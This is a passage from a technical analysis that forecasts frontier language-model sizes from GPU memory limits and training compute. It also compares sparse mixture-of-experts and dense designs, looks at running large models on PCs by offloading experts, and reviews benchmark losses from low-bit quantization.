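| Feynman system, 1,152 GPUs | perhaps 590 TB | about 16 ms | 3 | about 1,800 trillion |

The last two rows, for Rubin Ultra and Feynman, rely partly on guesses. NVIDIA announced 1 TB of memory per GPU for Rubin Ultra, but the reading speed is an assumption. For Feynman, the next generation, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* only that the company has unveiled a multi-rack system with 1,152 GPUs. The table assumes 512 GB per GPU. Real systems will be slower than these limits because the calculation leaves out the time for arithmetic and for moving data between chips.

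Other companies also build large domains. Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra links 64 chips with about 6 TB of memory. Google's Ironwood TPUs come in pods of up to 9,216 chips with some 1,770 TB, far more than any NVIDIA system on the market. But each TPU is wired directly to only a few neighbors, and data often has to pass through several chips, so the usable limit is much lower than the total. Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's Helios racks also compete at this scale, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

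Below the limit, extra experts improve a model somewhat and add little computation to training and prompt processing, because computation per token depends on active parameters. They slow generation only slightly as long as the chain stays short. A developer with memory to spare therefore has little reason not to use it for its best model, so the largest models should grow roughly in line with the HBM in a domain.

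The servers of 2023 and 2024 could serve models of at most about 1.3 trillion parameters at this speed, or half that at 8 bits per weight. GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion parameters according to a leak, was too big to serve that fast. Anyone who wanted to serve a better model quickly had to make it smaller. The 72-GPU racks raised the limit about twentyfold within a year or so, shortly before the open-weight series passed a trillion parameters.

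Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc reached a similar conclusion about training in a 2023 research poster. They found that going beyond 10 trillion parameters requires more HBM and a larger group of GPUs linked by fast connections. In their simulations, a 100-trillion-parameter model was feasible if each GPU also had up to a terabyte of slower memory.

### From the limit to a forecast

A developer may also lack the compute to train a model as large as the hardware allows. Combining the two constraints gives a model size for each year, but this requires several assumptions.

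For an MoE model with an eighth of its parameters active, take 120 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio, and for one with a thirtieth active, 240. (Both are far above Chinchilla's 20, partly because sparser models do best with more text.) Assume that a leading developer trains its 2026 model with $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which is what 200,000 H100s can do in three months. Then

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{1.3 \times 10^{27}}{6 \times 120}} \approx 1.3\ \text{trillion}$$

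active parameters, and eight times as many in total, or about 11 trillion. That would fit in a single GB200 rack.

For later years there may not be enough text. A 2028 model trained with $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations and with a thirtieth of its parameters active would ideally have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens. If only 200 trillion different tokens exist, that is 4.5 times too few. Developers could plausibly split the shortfall evenly, making the model 2.1 times larger than the ideal and training it on all the text 2.1 times. The model would then have 7.9 trillion active parameters and some 240 trillion in total. A shortage of text thus makes models larger, because developers put some of the compute they can't use on new text into extra parameters.

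| Year | Training operations | Share active | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1/8 | 0.17 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1/8 | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1/8 | 0.91 trillion | 7.3 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1/8 | 1.3 trillion | 11 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1/8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1/30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
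| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1/30 | 22 trillion | 670 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1/30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1/30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

In 2024, memory limited model size, because the hardware limit was well below the 4.2 trillion in the table. In every other year, the model fits or nearly fits in memory, and training compute limits its size. The switch to a thirtieth in 2028 assumes that Kyber racks will be common enough by then to make very sparse models practical.

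The 2023 figure is close to the leaked size of GPT-4, but the table's later figures look too high. The leading closed models of mid-2026 probably have 1 to 5 trillion parameters, and only the rumored size of Anthropic's Mythos comes near 11 trillion. NVIDIA also seems to expect customers to serve models smaller than that. Its performance projections for the Rubin rack include a 10-trillion-parameter model as a training example, but the serving examples range from 235 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

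### What could keep models smaller

The jump from 11 to 240 trillion parameters in two years is the least believable part of the table. Training compute grows 15-fold, which by itself would make the active part of the model 3.9 times larger. The sparser design needs twice as much text per parameter, which lowers the factor to 2.8. The data shortage multiplies it by 2.1, and spreading the parameters over more experts multiplies the total by another 3.75, making the model 22 times larger overall. Most of this growth comes from the extra experts and the shortage of text, and neither adds as much ability as the same growth from compute would. The larger model would be better, but by much less than one would expect from a 22-fold increase in size.

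Researchers also disagree about the best ratio of training text to parameters. Farseer, a newer scaling law, fits its data better than Chinchilla does at both ends of the range, and it predicts that the best ratio rises with compute. If so, the size of frontier models would grow more slowly than the square root of compute. But the training runs behind Farseer used at most about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 400,000 times fewer than the 2026 model in the table, and both laws are uncertain when extrapolated that far.

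Developers may get more out of fewer parameters. In 2025 this looked like a trend in China. MiniMax's M2 was much smaller than its M1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as an older Qwen model with 235 billion. But DeepSeek more than doubled the size of its next model, which some people had expected to shrink. Developers with good small models still have a reason to build large ones, because the same techniques usually improve both.

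Developers can also exceed the limit suggested by the table of domains, but this makes models slower and more expensive, and the effect grows with the model. DeepSeek V3 did not fit into any one of DeepSeek's servers, so the company spread each layer's experts over many of them. During training, it had to restrict each token to experts on at most four servers to save bandwidth. Bandwidth becomes a bigger problem in models with more active parameters, because more data has to move between chips for each token.

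More training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The model has to generate enormous numbers of tokens, and a big, slow model completes fewer attempts in the same time. If this became the main form of training, the best size might be well below what the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. But a model that is too small learns little from each attempt, and nobody has published a scaling law that determines the best size.

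The size of the next models also depends on when new hardware arrives. NVIDIA's Kyber rack was due in 2027, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relays a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that the large circuit board connecting the rack's GPUs is proving too hard to make. NVIDIA has also reportedly dropped a stopgap that would have joined two current racks, after its biggest customers objected. The company said only that its roadmap is intact. If the report is right, the largest Rubin Ultra domain of 2027 will have no more GPUs than today's racks.

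A 72-GPU Rubin Ultra rack may have less memory than the Rubin rack it is meant to succeed. HBM is scarce, and NVIDIA is testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 GB instead of the announced 1 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. With these versions, the rack would hold 13.8 or 18.4 TB, compared with 20.7 TB for the Rubin rack. A Kyber rack would hold at most 37 TB, a quarter of what NVIDIA announced. Levi Li (2026) writes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that AI developers might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

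How much this matters depends on what developers want to build. A 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 would be impractical on such racks. But the Rubin racks already on sale can serve models of up to 83 trillion parameters, 30 times the size of Kimi K3. NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 of these racks a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Developers that use other chips may not have to wait. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* says the delay gives AMD and Google a timing advantage. For the next two years or so, then, most models seem likely to stay well below the limit set by HBM per domain, so it probably won't determine their size.

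### How Erdil's forecasts have held up

Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. The forecast concerned GPT-5 and Claude 4, which then seemed likely to arrive in the first half of 2025, and it was probably wrong about the timing. Going by the remark from Cursor's chief executive, even GPT-5.4, from the spring of 2026, was somewhat smaller than GPT-4. The open-weight series did not pass GPT-4 until July 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 most likely were larger, so the return to GPT-4's size seems to have come about a year later than Erdil expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of these models, and their figures could still show this conclusion to be wrong.

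Erdil also gave a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation first appeared. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that period ends in August 2028. If the models of 2025 had 1 to 1.5 trillion parameters, tenfold growth would bring them to 10 to 15 trillion. Estimates for mid-2026 are already two to five times the 2025 size, and if Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, most or all of the tenfold growth came in the first year. Given that pace, a chance of about 50 percent now seems more reasonable than 60.

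Erdil also considered a model with 100 trillion parameters, 50 times as many as GPT-4. On 2024 hardware, a company could have served it at 10 to 20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million output tokens. That approaches the cost of hiring a person, and Erdil guessed that most customers would get better value from a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters with more time to reason. At 4 bits per weight and with half the memory free for caches, the larger model would need 89 servers with H200s but only five of the newer Rubin racks. Those racks would make it much cheaper to serve, but they would also make the smaller model cheaper, so the comparison still holds.

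### Three growth rates to 2030

The table starts from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in mid-2026 and, for comparison, from the rumored 10 trillion.

| Growth per year | What would produce it | 2030, from 2.8 trillion | 2030, from 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: × 1.15 | Demand and long reasoning keep models small | 4.9 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Middle: × 1.7 | Size follows the square root of training compute | 23 trillion | 84 trillion |
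| High: × 3 | Developers fill each new generation of hardware | 230 trillion | 810 trillion |

The low rate is about how fast frontier models grew between GPT-4 and K3, when serving costs mattered most. Growth would continue at that rate if users kept using new compute as fast as companies could install it, or if scarce HBM made every extra gigabyte of weights expensive.

The middle rate requires training compute to triple each year, roughly what the forecast above assumes from 2026 to 2030, while the share of active parameters and the ratio of text to parameters stay the same. Parameter count then grows as the square root of compute, or about 1.7 times a year. A 23-trillion-parameter model at K3's 4.25 bits per parameter takes 12.4 TB, which two of today's Rubin racks could hold with plenty of room for caches. Models could therefore grow at this rate despite the delay of Kyber, and even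 with a cut in Rubin Ultra's memory.

The high rate matches the forecast's growth from 11 to 790 trillion. For models to grow that fast, Kyber or something similar must arrive on time with most of its announced memory, models must become much sparser, and customers must be willing to pay for them. The open-weight series came close to this rate only while it was catching up with GPT-4.

The middle rate seems most likely. Growth of 15 percent a year looks too slow, because training compute is still growing quickly and existing racks have room for larger models. Tripling every year would require developers to use much more of that room than they have so far. A Rubin rack could hold thirteen copies of K3's weights, but Moonshot AI still kept K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters.

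## Mixture-of-experts models: less computation, more memory

Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, could do the same amount of computation with 104 billion. At 4.25 bits each, those parameters would take about 55 GB, which a well-equipped PC can hold. Most of the gap between K3's size and a PC's memory therefore comes from experts that the current token doesn't use. On devices, though, a small mixture-of-experts model has the advantage of running several times as fast as a dense model of the same size.

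### One token's path through the experts

A token passes through a model's layers as a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in K3. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from the earlier text. Then, in 92 of K3's 93 layers, a small network called the router computes a score for each of the layer's 896 experts. The layer runs the 16 experts with the highest scores, plus two shared experts that every token uses. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PagedMoE*, write the combined output of the $K$ chosen experts as

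$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the token's list of numbers, $E_i(x)$ is the output of the $i$-th chosen expert, and $g_i$ is a weight based on its score. The result goes on to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 896 experts.

K3 has 92 × 896 = 82,432 of these routed experts and uses 1,472 of them per token. The next token usually needs a different set. The program running the model can't determine the set in advance, because each router works on the output of the layer before it. If the choices were random, 100 tokens would use more than 80 percent of the experts and 250 tokens about 99 percent.

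Models reuse recent experts more often than they would if they chose at random. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model that uses 10 of 512 experts in each layer, on a PC. They kept recently used experts in 24 GiB of RAM, enough for about 13 percent of the experts at 4 bits per weight. This cache supplied 57 percent of the expert data the model needed. The PC had to fetch the other 43 percent from its drive, about 1.6 GB for every token. The PC still has to store all the experts, and the model's speed depends on whether the ones it needs are in RAM or on the drive.

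### Is the active share still falling?

The table shows the active share of several large open-weight models. The active counts for Mixtral and the two DeepSeek models come from Digital Applied's *MoE Architecture in 2026* (2026), a consultancy's blog post. Those for Kimi K2 and K3 come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* and Moonshot AI.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
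|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |

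The share of parameters active for each token fell by a factor of about nine between Mixtral and Kimi K2 and has not fallen since. From Mixtral to K2, total parameters grew sevenfold while active parameters shrank slightly, so all of the growth was in experts not used for a given token. From K2 to K3, active parameters grew 3.2-fold and total parameters 2.7-fold.

The share of routed experts used for each token is still falling slightly. DeepSeek V3 uses 8 of 256 (3.1 percent), K2 uses 8 of 384 (2.1 percent) and K3 uses 16 of 896 (1.8 percent). K3's overall share of active parameters is higher because more than half of them belong to parts that every token uses, such as attention. Some developers are also still adding experts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, and still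 activates 33 billion parameters.

Hardware may explain why the active share has leveled off. For *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained MoE models at Amazon with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of training operations, their fitted formula predicts that sparser models are better throughout the range they tested, down to an active share of 1.5 percent. But very sparse models use the chips less efficiently, partly because more data has to move between chips. For a fixed amount of time on a fixed group of chips, a less sparse model performed better. In their example, four servers running for five days could not complete the planned training at active shares below 4 percent. The large open models have settled close to that share, though developers train them on far bigger systems with different limits.

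The forecast in the previous section assumed that frontier models would activate an eighth of their parameters through 2027 and a thirtieth from 2028. Open-weight models reached a thirtieth in 2025. If the leading closed models are equally sparse, they activate a smaller share of their parameters than the forecast assumed.

### Sparse or dense, for the same memory

A dense model should make better use of a 24 GB graphics card than a sparse model with the same number of parameters and the same training text, since it applies all its weights to every token. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) confirms this for tiny models with 85 million parameters. The dense model was clearly better, but it did about 93 times as much computation in the part of each layer that experts replace.

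An MoE model can make up for this by training on more text. Training compute depends on active parameters, so a model that activates a quarter of its weights can train on four times as many tokens as a dense model of the same total size, using the same compute. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula to results from training more than 280 models with up to 5 billion parameters. It estimates that an MoE model with 1.1 billion total parameters, four experts and 32 billion training tokens does better than a dense model of the same total size trained on 8 billion tokens.

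They also calculated the best number of experts per layer for different training budgets and amounts of memory. Their models use one expert per token, so a 1 in the table means a dense model is best. The calculation assumes 16 bits per weight and includes a KV cache of 16,000 tokens.

| Training operations | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
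| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models perform better than mixture-of-experts models when training compute is plentiful and memory is tight. A dense model that fills 24 GB and is trained with 10²³ operations already learns from more than 100 tokens per parameter. Training on more text would add little, and using more weights for each token helps more.

Developers often train small models with budgets at which dense models do better in the table. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. A 24 GB card storing weights in 4 bits holds about as many as an 80 GB card does at 16 bits, so the 80 GB column roughly applies to it. Even in that column, a dense model does better at 10²⁴ operations.

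The formula may be unreliable in that corner of the table because it extrapolates from much smaller training runs and covers only large, undivided experts. Newer models split experts into smaller pieces, which Ludziejewski and colleagues expected to work better. In *MobileMoE* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues at Meta trained three models of this kind for phones, each on about 6 trillion tokens. They estimated that a phone app can use roughly 5 GB of memory. The smallest model has 1.26 billion parameters, so it was trained on almost 5,000 tokens per parameter, far into the range where the older formula would favor a dense model. It still matched or beat dense models of similar size with a fraction of the computation. However, other developers had trained most of those dense models on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using experts.

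Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, ran a more controlled comparison. They gave sparse and dense models the same total parameters, compute and text, but trained the sparse ones on the text more than once. The sparse models performed better when they activated about 20 percent of their parameters, both at 2 billion and at 7 billion parameters. But these runs used only about 10²¹ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, a range in which MoE models already come out ahead in the table. Nobody seems to have run a comparison this controlled with the amount of compute that developers now use to train small models.

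Studies of memory limits agree more closely on how sparse a small MoE model should be. The three MobileMoE models activate 17 to 24 percent of their parameters, close to the 20 percent that Li and colleagues found and far above the 3 to 4 percent of the large open models. Tencent researchers also found in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) that the best active share falls as total size grows. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), which covers models that can run the same layers more than once, the best design for 3 GB has 8 experts and runs its layers twice, while the best design for 10 GB has 16 experts and runs its layers once.

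Making a model sparser than this moderately increases the total parameters it needs. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) fitted a formula to models with up to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. The formula implies that a model that uses half as many experts per token needs about 27 percent more total parameters to be equally good.

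Dense models are again the better choice at the very smallest sizes, below about 0.25 GB by Chen and colleagues' estimate. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) says that the model, which runs in less than 300 MB, has a dense design because experts would have taken too much memory.

### Why sparse models are fast on devices

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of an MoE model just as it does that of a dense one, except that only the active weights count:

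$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of active weights}}$$

A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, takes up 15.9 GB at 4.25 bits per weight, so it needs a laptop with more than 16 GB of memory. To generate each token, it reads only the active weights, which come to 1.6 GB. Two modules of ordinary DDR5 RAM deliver about 102 GB per second, which limits the model to 64 tokens per second. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would have to read all 15.9 GB for each token, which would limit it to 6.4 tokens per second.

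*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares two Alibaba models of similar size, the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, and the dense Qwen3.5-27B. At 4.25 bits per weight, the sparse model takes 18.6 GB and the dense one 14.3 GB. On the same laptop, the sparse model could generate at most 64 tokens per second and the dense one at most 7, so the sparse model could be nine times as fast while using 30 percent more memory.

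*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters active, with a dense Llama model of 1 billion parameters. On a 16 GB MacBook Pro, OLMoE generated 114.5 tokens per second and the Llama model generated 127.4. On an 8 GB Jetson, a small developer board, OLMoE generated 22.9 and the Llama model 33.4. The researchers conclude that on hardware like the Jetson, the resources needed to run a model depend on its total parameters rather than its active ones.

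That is right for memory, since OLMoE needed slightly more than the Jetson's 8 GB, but their measurements contradict it for speed. Multiplying each dense model's file size by its speed gives the rate at which the device read weights, which is 87 to 103 GB per second on the MacBook and 24 to 27 on the Jetson. At those rates, a dense model as large as OLMoE's 4.2 GB file would generate 21 to 24 tokens per second on the MacBook and about 6 on the Jetson. OLMoE was about five times as fast as that on the MacBook and nearly four times as fast on the Jetson.

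All these speeds are well below the theoretical limit. Apple rates the MacBook's memory at 200 GB per second, about twice what the models achieved. If the laptop above also reaches about half its rated memory speed, the model with 30 billion parameters would run at around 30 tokens per second, which is still comfortable to use. Chen and colleagues found a similar gain on phones. On a Galaxy S25 and an iPhone 16 Pro, their smallest model generated text 2.2 to 3.4 times as fast as a dense model that needs about the same amount of memory.

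MoE models are most useful on machines with large but slow memory. Suppose a desktop has 128 GB of unified memory that delivers 250 GB per second. A dense model that takes up 100 GB could generate at most 2.5 tokens per second, a speed that makes most of the memory useless for dense models. An MoE model of the same size with a twentieth of its weights active could reach 50 tokens per second. On a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that delivers 1,800 GB per second, a dense model of 28 GB can reach 64 tokens per second. Such a card is short of memory rather than speed, so a dense model is often the better choice there.

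### Keeping experts in RAM or on a drive

If a model is too big for the graphics card, its owner can keep the parts that every token uses on the card and the experts elsewhere, most obviously in system RAM. This is called offloading. The link between the card and the rest of the PC is slow, however. *TriMoE* (2026) gives its speed as 64 GB per second and describes it as a severe bottleneck for systems that hold more than 90 percent of their expert weights in RAM. Many programs therefore leave the experts in RAM and run them on the CPU. On Lin and colleagues' PC, the CPU ran one expert in about 0.095 milliseconds, while just copying the expert's weights to the card took at least 0.114 milliseconds.

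Qwen3.5-397B has 387 billion parameters in its routed experts, which take up about 193 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Each token uses 3.8 GB of them. A PC with enough RAM to hold them all, and which reads from it at 102 GB per second, could generate at most 27 tokens per second.

Few PCs have that much RAM, so several groups have stored the experts on an SSD, a fast flash drive, and used RAM as a cache. The difficulty is choosing which experts to keep in RAM. In *FlashMoE*, Kim, Lee and Han (2026) trained a small model to make that choice based on how recently and how often each expert was used. Their system ran up to 2.6 times as fast as earlier ones.

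PagedMoE, a system by Lin and colleagues, stores each expert so that the first few bits of each weight form a rough version of the expert. For every token, the system reads more bits for the experts that matter more. If it later needs a better version of an expert already in RAM, it reads only the missing bits. The researchers tested it on a PC with an RTX 5090, 64 GB of RAM and a fast SSD. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ik_llama.cpp is an existing program for running models on PCs.

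| Method | Expert cache in RAM | Qwen3.5-397B, tokens per second | GLM-5.2, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ik_llama.cpp, about 4 bits | 32 GiB | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| PagedMoE, 4 bits | 24 GiB | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| PagedMoE, 2.5 bits on average | 24 GiB | 8.9 | 2.6 |

At 2.5 bits, Qwen3.5's test scores stayed close to those of a standard 4-bit version. GLM-5.2 lost about three points on a test of school mathematics.

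### When offloading becomes too slow for agents

An agent may write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, code and commands in one long task. Kimi K3 ran at 62 tokens per second on Moonshot AI's own service at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, so it would need 27 minutes to write that much. Qwen3.5-397B takes about three hours in PagedMoE's fastest setting and 11 hours with ik_llama.cpp. GLM-5.2 takes between 11 and 36 hours. So below about 10 tokens per second, agents are practical only for jobs that can run overnight, and below about 1 token per second, even overnight jobs become unrealistic.

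Kimi K3 falls below that lower limit on a PC like this one. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists 64 or more data-center chips as the recommended setup. The figure of 55 GB per token applies only if all active weights are stored at 4.25 bits. The released version needs about 136 GB per token because it stores the parts that every token uses at 16 bits. If the owner compressed those parts to 4.25 bits too, they would take up 29 GB and just fit on an RTX 5090, leaving 26 GB of experts to fetch for each token.

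The SSD in Lin and colleagues' PC uses a quarter of the connections that a graphics card does, so it can deliver at most 16 GB per second. At that speed, fetching K3's experts takes about 1.6 seconds per token, or 46 hours for 100,000 tokens. The RAM cache would help little, because it could hold less than 2 percent of K3's experts. Even if it supplied a third of the data, the speed would stay below one token per second. More RAM would not solve the problem either, because a PC with room for all of K3 but ordinary RAM speed could read 55 GB at most 1.9 times per second.

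Running several agents at once doesn't make up for the slow speed as it would in a data center, because their tokens need different experts. *OLED-MoE* (2026) found that offloading works best for single requests and small batches. (It tested diffusion language models, which generate several tokens together.)

The speeds in the table cover only writing, because Lin and colleagues started measuring after the model had processed its prompt. Every time an agent opens a file or runs a command, the model also has to process the result, and a few hundred tokens are enough to involve most of the experts. For Qwen3.5-397B, the PC then has to read up to 193 GB from the SSD, which takes about 12 seconds per result, or 40 minutes for 200 results. Reading K3's 1,445 GB of experts takes about 90 seconds, so 200 results would add five hours to the 46 hours of writing.

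## Fewer bits per weight and less memory for context

A model runs at full speed only if all of it fits in fast memory, so people who can't add memory have to reduce how much the model needs. They can store each weight in fewer bits, or choose a design that needs less memory for its context, the text it is working on. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 has already cut models to about a quarter of their original size, and they can probably shrink by another factor of two or three at most.

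### How rounding works

Quantization programs usually give each group of weights a shared scale, as in Kimi K3's 4-bit format, though often with 128 weights in a group instead of 32. They then round every weight to the nearest of a few multiples of that scale. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, write the stored weight as

$$\hat{w} = s \times c$$

where $s$ is the group's scale and $c$ is a small whole number. With 4 bits, $c$ can take 16 values, for example −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0372 becomes 0.04 and a weight of 0.0031 becomes 0. With 2 bits only four values remain, and "ternary" weights have three: −1, 0 and 1.

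The cost per weight is the logarithm of the number of levels plus a share of the 16-bit scale:

$$\log_2(\text{levels}) + \frac{16}{128}$$

This gives 3.125 bits per weight for a 3-bit format, 2.125 for a 2-bit format and 1.71 for a ternary one. Rounding error grows quickly as the number of bits falls this low. For weights that follow a bell curve, Sukthanker and Cameron put the average squared error at about 4 percent of the weights' variance with 3 bits, 15 percent with 2 bits and 19 percent with ternary weights.

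Labels such as "2-bit" often apply to only part of a model. Popular 2-bit files of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B take 2.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, because their makers keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a "1.58-bit" model whose vocabulary table stays at 16 bits, so the whole file averages 6.47 bits per parameter.

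### Rounding after training and training with rounding

Rounding the weights of a finished model takes little computing power. Simple rounding treats each weight separately. Better methods, such as the widely used GPTQ, round one column of weights at a time and adjust the remaining columns to compensate, using sample text to determine which errors matter. *RoleQ* (2026) converts a model with 8 billion parameters to 1.59 bits per weight in three to four hours on one data-center GPU.

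Quantization-aware training takes more computation. The developer keeps a precise copy of every weight but runs the model with the rounded versions. Training then corrects the precise copies as if the weights had not been rounded. Small corrections add up until a weight crosses the halfway point between two levels and rounds to the other one. Training therefore produces weights that work well after rounding.

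Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2. According to the company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, quantization often hurts reasoning models badly because their outputs are long. Moonshot therefore trained the expert weights with 4-bit rounding during post-training, the phase after a model learns from its main body of text. Its published benchmark results all come from the 4-bit version. The files take 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for Kimi K2, as Willison noted. For Kimi K3, the company began training with rounding at the fine-tuning stage, according to the model card that vessl reproduces.

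Starting low-bit training earlier doesn't necessarily help. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, ParetoQ, which covered models with up to 8 billion parameters. In that comparison, models did better when about 90 percent of the training budget was used at full precision and the rest for low-bit training than when training was low-bit from the start.

### Measured losses from 8 bits to about 1.6

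Storing weights at 8 or 4 bits usually reduces a model's performance only slightly. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found drops of 1 to 4 percent in most cases. But even at 8 bits, Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost 17 percent on a test of judging film reviews.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, rounded finished reasoning models with several methods and tested the results. Qwen3-4B averaged 72.5 percent on six reasoning benchmarks at 16 bits. Simple 4-bit rounding lowered this to 61.2, while four better methods kept it between 70.7 and 73.2. At 3 bits the same model scored between 45.7 and 67.1, depending on the method. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B, went from 74.8 to between 64.4 and 74.7 at 3 bits. (Most of these benchmarks used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.)

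Training with rounding makes a large difference below 4 bits. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the rounded model generates its own answers and the original model corrects the rounded model's choice of each next token. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The "rounded" columns show results from the better of two methods for rounding after training.

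| Model | 16 bits | 3 bits, rounded | 3 bits, trained | 2 bits, rounded | 2 bits, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 11.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 19.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 76.4 | 79.2 | 33.9 | 70.7 |

Larger models lose less when quantized, but the table also shows that 2 bits can be a poor use of memory. Qwen3-4B at 3 bits scores 76.3 and needs about 1.6 GB if all its weights are quantized, while Qwen3-8B at 2 bits scores 70.7 and needs about 2.2 GB. With these methods, the smaller model stored more precisely is the better choice for someone with 2.2 GB to spare.

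The best results below 2 bits come from PrismML, a company that sells low-bit versions of open models. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* reports these averages over 15 benchmarks for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B:

| Version | True bits per weight | Size of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 54 GB | 85.1 |
| Conventional "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| Conventional "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
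| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

Current software stores each ternary weight in a 2-bit slot, so the ternary version actually takes 7.2 GB.

These are the company's own measurements, and outsiders found larger losses in its smaller models. Sukthanker and Cameron tested PrismML's ternary version of Qwen3-8B on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. It solved 24.4 percent of the problems, while the original solved 71.2 percent. PrismML's larger model fell only from 93.3 to 87.5 percent on the 2026 contest, probably partly because of its size. In *RoleQ*'s tests, another ternary version of Qwen3-8B, made with a method called CAT-Q, scored 52.9 percent on the knowledge test MMLU. Sukthanker and Cameron measured 73.0 percent for the original and 64.4 percent for PrismML's version, so the method matters a lot at this precision.

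### Small errors in long answers

A model generates each token from the ones before it, so a mistake can affect everything after it. If rounding caused one serious mistake per 10,000 tokens and the model never corrected any, a 200-token answer would have a 98 percent chance of being unaffected, but a 20,000-token chain of reasoning would have only a 14 percent chance. Real models do correct some of their mistakes, so this exaggerates the effect.

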